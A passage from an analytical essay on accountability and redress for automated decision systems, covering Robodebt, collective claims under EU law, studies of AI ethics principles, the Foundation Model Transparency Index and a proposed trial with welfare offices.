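In the assessment list of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, "redress by design" includes plans to detect, audit and correct wrong decisions, even those a system makes when it is working as intended. A team that plans only for malfunctions will have nothing to offer people harmed by the system's ordinary errors.

For the welfare office, redress could mean sending a refusal letter that shows the income the software counted and where each amount came from, with a form for disputing any of the amounts. The form would go to a caseworker who could override the software and pay the claim. The office would keep its logs at least until the deadline for appeals had passed, and might pay part of the benefit while an appeal was pending. It would then have to recover money from people who lost, but without these payments the claimant could lose her flat before she won her appeal.

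The software would also label each refusal with a code for its reason. If five appeals against refusals with the same code succeeded, the office would have to stop using the rule behind those refusals and check every refusal based on it. Suppose the back-payment error affects 1,000 people a year and 3% of them successfully appeal. The office would lose about one such appeal every 12 days, so the fifth would trigger the check after roughly two months. The other 97% would get their money without appealing. Under this five-appeal limit, Carney's decision and a few more like it could have stopped Robodebt in 2017.

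Adding these features later is much harder, because an office can't search for refusals based on a certain rule if nobody recorded which rule the software used. But building them in doesn't ensure that managers will use them. A manager who doesn't want to repay 1,000 people can raise the trigger from five appeals to fifty, and the people who would have benefited from the lower number will probably never hear about the change.

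### Correcting everyone at once

Many critics think complaints are the wrong tool for errors of this kind. Few people complain, and those who do are often better educated or have help from a lawyer or charity. Each of them sees only one letter, so nobody outside the office can tell a faulty rule from a careless caseworker. The office can also settle with the few who persist, then carry on as before. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her Robodebt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated the debt as zero. This helped her but left the court with no debt to rule on. A second test case had to go ahead before the government conceded in November 2019 that this kind of debt was unlawful.

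Collective redress avoids many of the difficulties of suing alone. In a class action or similar claim, people who suffered the same wrong share the costs, and the defendant can't end the case by paying one of them. Many cases considered together can also show a pattern. In 2021, a court approved the settlement of a class action over Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation for about 400,000 people, an average of about A$280 each before legal costs, on top of the refunds and cancelled debts.

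A$280 was not much for someone who had spent years worrying about a debt they didn't owe, and the government settled without admitting liability. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, later questioned the ministers and officials responsible. In 2023 it called the scheme "crude and cruel". The class action's lawyers used evidence from the inquiry to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the compensation it had agreed to before officials had to explain themselves. One case can't prove that this would happen elsewhere, but it is a good reason to require an explanation from those responsible even when compensation is paid quickly.

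A weakness of collective claims is that people harmed by the same rule can suffer very different losses. One claimant may borrow from her parents for a month while another is evicted. Some people the software refused because of a back payment earned too much to qualify even without it. Australia could refund most people automatically because it knew what each had paid. The Netherlands gave recognised victims a flat sum and then assessed their further losses one by one, which was fairer to those who had lost most but took years. An office could combine the two approaches by rerunning every affected claim at once, paying the missing benefit without waiting for applications, and holding individual hearings only for people with larger losses.

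EU law makes collective claims easier against companies than against public offices. Since June 2023, the Representative Actions Directive has let approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers, and such a claim can be based on a breach of the AI Act. A consumer group could therefore sue a lender whose high-risk credit scoring system breached the Act. The 1,000 housing benefit claimants are not the welfare office's consumers, so they would have to rely on Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets a non-profit organisation act for people who ask it to, or on whatever group claims their national law allows. Either way, someone would first have to identify the claimants, and probably only the welfare office has a list of them.

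## Whether a separate heading changes what organisations do

The 1,000 housing benefit claimants need the welfare office to rerun their claims, whether its rules put that duty under accountability, fairness or human oversight. A separate heading is worth having only if it makes the office more likely to rerun them. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from counts of what principles contain, an experiment on a code of ethics, and records of what AI developers disclose.

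### Principles that name accountability

In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Fjeld, Achten and colleagues coded 36 prominent sets of AI principles from governments, companies, campaign groups and others. Accountability was a theme in 97% of them, but only about half called for evaluation or auditing, about a fifth for a way to appeal, and about a tenth for a remedy after an automated decision.

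The 97% covers every document that fell under Fjeld and colleagues' broad accountability category, which also included impact assessments and legal liability. A document could therefore count without using the word "accountability" or giving it a separate heading. About 70% called for accountability by name.

A newer and larger count, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), covered 200 guidelines and found accountability or liability in about two thirds of them. The two teams chose different documents and drew the categories differently, so this result isn't evidence that accountability became less popular after 2020. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, counted auditability with transparency. The rise in accountability's share of AI rules that Giardini and Fritz recorded also came from a change of categories.

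### A code of ethics and 168 developers

Principles that name no mechanisms might still influence the people who read them. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer.

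About half the participants, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. For each of 11 short scenarios, everyone then chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario. In one scenario, which resembled Volkswagen's emissions cheating, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would write the software that evaded the test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

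This doesn't prove that the code had no effect, because the groups were fairly small. If the code had raised the share choosing one action from 50% to 70%, a comparison of 49 professionals with 56 would have missed the difference more than 40% of the time, even with only one scenario to test. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies of other codes that found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

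The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what a detailed code adds to a general statement. This is fairly close to the question about headings, since most organisations that publish AI principles already say they want to behave ethically. But the participants decided alone about a fictional company, with no manager or auditor to answer to, so the experiment couldn't test whether a heading leads an organisation to put someone in charge of appeals or audits.

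None of the 19 students who later mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had agreed to write the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. McNamara and colleagues suggest that such examples might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. But students who follow such news may already have cared more about the issue.

There is less evidence about whole organisations. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) reports that more than 350 stakeholders took part in piloting the expert group's checklist. The pilot helped the group revise its questions, but it wasn't designed to test whether organisations that answered them went on to hire auditors or reverse more wrong decisions. The 2025 review of Utrecht's municipality gives more direct evidence because it looked at guidelines in use, and it found that staff applied them inconsistently.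 However, it covered only one municipality and had no comparison group, so Utrecht might have done worse without guidelines.

### An index that gained accountability and lost redress

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt for many purposes, on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each company makes public. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the index and published the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same indicators, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine of them unchanged.

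| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Group of indicators called "accountability" | No | No | Yes |
| Redress for harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Appeals when a company enforces its usage policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security and misuse incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | No | No | Yes |
| Outside evaluation of risks | Yes | Yes | Yes, with new wording |

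The three indicators in the new accountability group cover whether a company discloses a body that reviews important issues before a model's release, a policy to protect whistleblowers, and its commitments to governments. In the same revision, the researchers removed the indicator on redress and replaced the one on appeals. They wanted to cover recent developments and stop giving points for vague answers, and probably weren't making a claim about what accountability means. Still, anyone who read only the headings would think the Index started covering accountability in 2025, when it no longer covered what happens to people who have been harmed.

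Redress had been one of seven indicators on a model's impact. Companies averaged 11% on these indicators in 2023 and 15% in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues list the four impact indicators on which no company scored in 2024. Redress isn't among them, so at least one company disclosed a way to seek it.

In 2025, companies earned an average of 43% of the points for monitoring a model after release. This category had seven indicators, including those on incidents and on letting outsiders report flaws. IBM met all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. Five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. These figures can't show whether companies had become more or less open about incidents, because earlier editions didn't cover them.

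Partnership on AI's more recent *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models. It rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations over the previous year as moderate among a few leaders and limited among the rest. Companies disclosed some security incidents voluntarily but often overlooked broader harms to users and society. The public still doesn't know how common serious incidents are.

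### Companies disclose more when someone asks

The Index is better evidence about the effect of outside questions than about headings. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to answer all 100 questions, challenged some of the answers, and published the result. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Wan and colleagues report that some companies also set up internal processes for answering the Index. This somewhat supports the idea that a specific list can lead a company to put someone in charge.

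However, the researchers could not make companies answer. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average score fell by 17 points in the same year, partly because the indicators were stricter and the group of companies was different, but seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse.

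Wan and colleagues also discuss a promise that companies made to the Biden administration to protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had signed the commitments had published nothing about how they were keeping this one. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, some for the first time because the researchers had asked. The two groups of companies differ, and a company that describes its measures doesn't necessarily have good ones. But questions from researchers who would publish the answers seem to have prompted more disclosure from some companies than a written commitment did.

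Companies that sign up to rules may score higher for reasons other than the rules. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including one that signed only part of it, scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that hadn't. Wan and colleagues don't think the code caused this, because it came out midway through their work. Without IBM, which scored 95, the gap also shrinks to about 4 points. Similarly, a survey that found more audits at companies with an accountability heading might not show that the heading led to them, since companies that favour audits may be more likely to adopt it.

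### Five texts compared

Another way to look for an effect is to check whether texts with an accountability heading contain more of the mechanisms.

| | Separate heading? | Outside audit | Reporting harm | Trade-off record | Redress | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group's guidelines | Yes | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | None |
| NIST framework | Shared with transparency | Suggested | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | None |
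| GDPR | Yes, in Article 5(2) | Regulators may audit | Required for data breaches | Partly, in impact assessments | Required | Fines |
| AI Act | Only in a recital | Required for some high-risk systems | Required for serious incidents | Required in the provider's documentation | Partly, through complaints and explanations | Fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Required yearly for large developers | Required for critical safety incidents | No general duty | No right for the public to sue | Fines |

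The expert group's voluntary guidelines have a separate accountability heading and recommend all four mechanisms. Illinois's SB 315 has no such heading. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a law on transparency, safety and reporting, yet it requires the kind of audit that the expert group could only recommend. The law offers nothing to someone like the benefit claimant, however, so it is not a complete substitute for the accountability requirement in the guidelines.

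The GDPR sets out accountability separately in Article 5(2), but other articles provide for complaints, compensation and fines. A claimant could rely on those articles even if lawmakers deleted Article 5(2), so the GDPR's strong mechanisms are weaker evidence for a separate heading than they seem.

The differences in this table have more to do with whether a text is binding than with whether it has a separate accountability heading. All three laws have sanctions, and neither voluntary text does. Among the laws, the one with a clear heading has the best redress, and the one without a heading has the broadest yearly audit duty.

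The comparison also slightly favours the expert group's guidelines, because four of its six columns come from the group's own account of what accountability includes. Columns based on Bovens's definition might instead cover who can question the organisation, and the guidelines would look much weaker.

More importantly, the table compares only texts, and organisations can ignore a duty or do more than it requires. The table also can't show whether the heading in the expert group's guidelines had an indirect effect. The heading may have helped keep lawmakers thinking about audits, even though the final AI Act hardly uses it, or lawmakers may have written the same duties because product safety law already worked that way.

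### A trial with welfare offices

A better study would keep the duties and penalties the same and vary only the heading. For example, a government introducing an assessment form for welfare offices that use software to decide claims could randomly assign each office one of two versions. Both would ask the same questions about audits, incidents, trade-offs and redress, but one would group them under "accountability" and the other would spread them across the remaining six requirements.

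Half the offices using each version would also have to name a manager responsible for the answers. Otherwise, a good result for the heading might only mean that offices with an accountability section were more likely to put somebody in charge. If naming a manager worked equally well with either version, the government could require a named manager and drop the debate over headings.

Researchers could measure the effect on claimants by submitting 50 fictional claims to each office, with the offices' agreement. Every claim would include a back payment that the software miscounts. The researchers would appeal every refusal, record how many each office reversed, and check later whether it had fixed the rule.

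Suppose offices without the heading reverse 30% of these refusals and offices with it reverse 40%. The number of offices a study needs to detect this difference depends on how similar the decisions within each office are. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the study would need about 50 offices if the correlation between decisions in the same office is 0.05, and about 150 if it is 0.2. The higher correlation is probably more realistic, because one manager often decides how an office handles appeals.

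If no government agreed to a trial, researchers could compare cities' appeal records before and after some of them adopt a separate accountability heading. This would be cheaper but less convincing, because cities often rewrite their AI rules after a scandal, and the scandal alone might make caseworkers more careful.

The results of either study could differ for companies. Welfare offices already answer to tribunals and elected councils, so a separate heading may add little for them. A private lender that answers to no comparable body might gain more if the heading prompted it to set up an appeals team, or it might find the heading easier to ignore.
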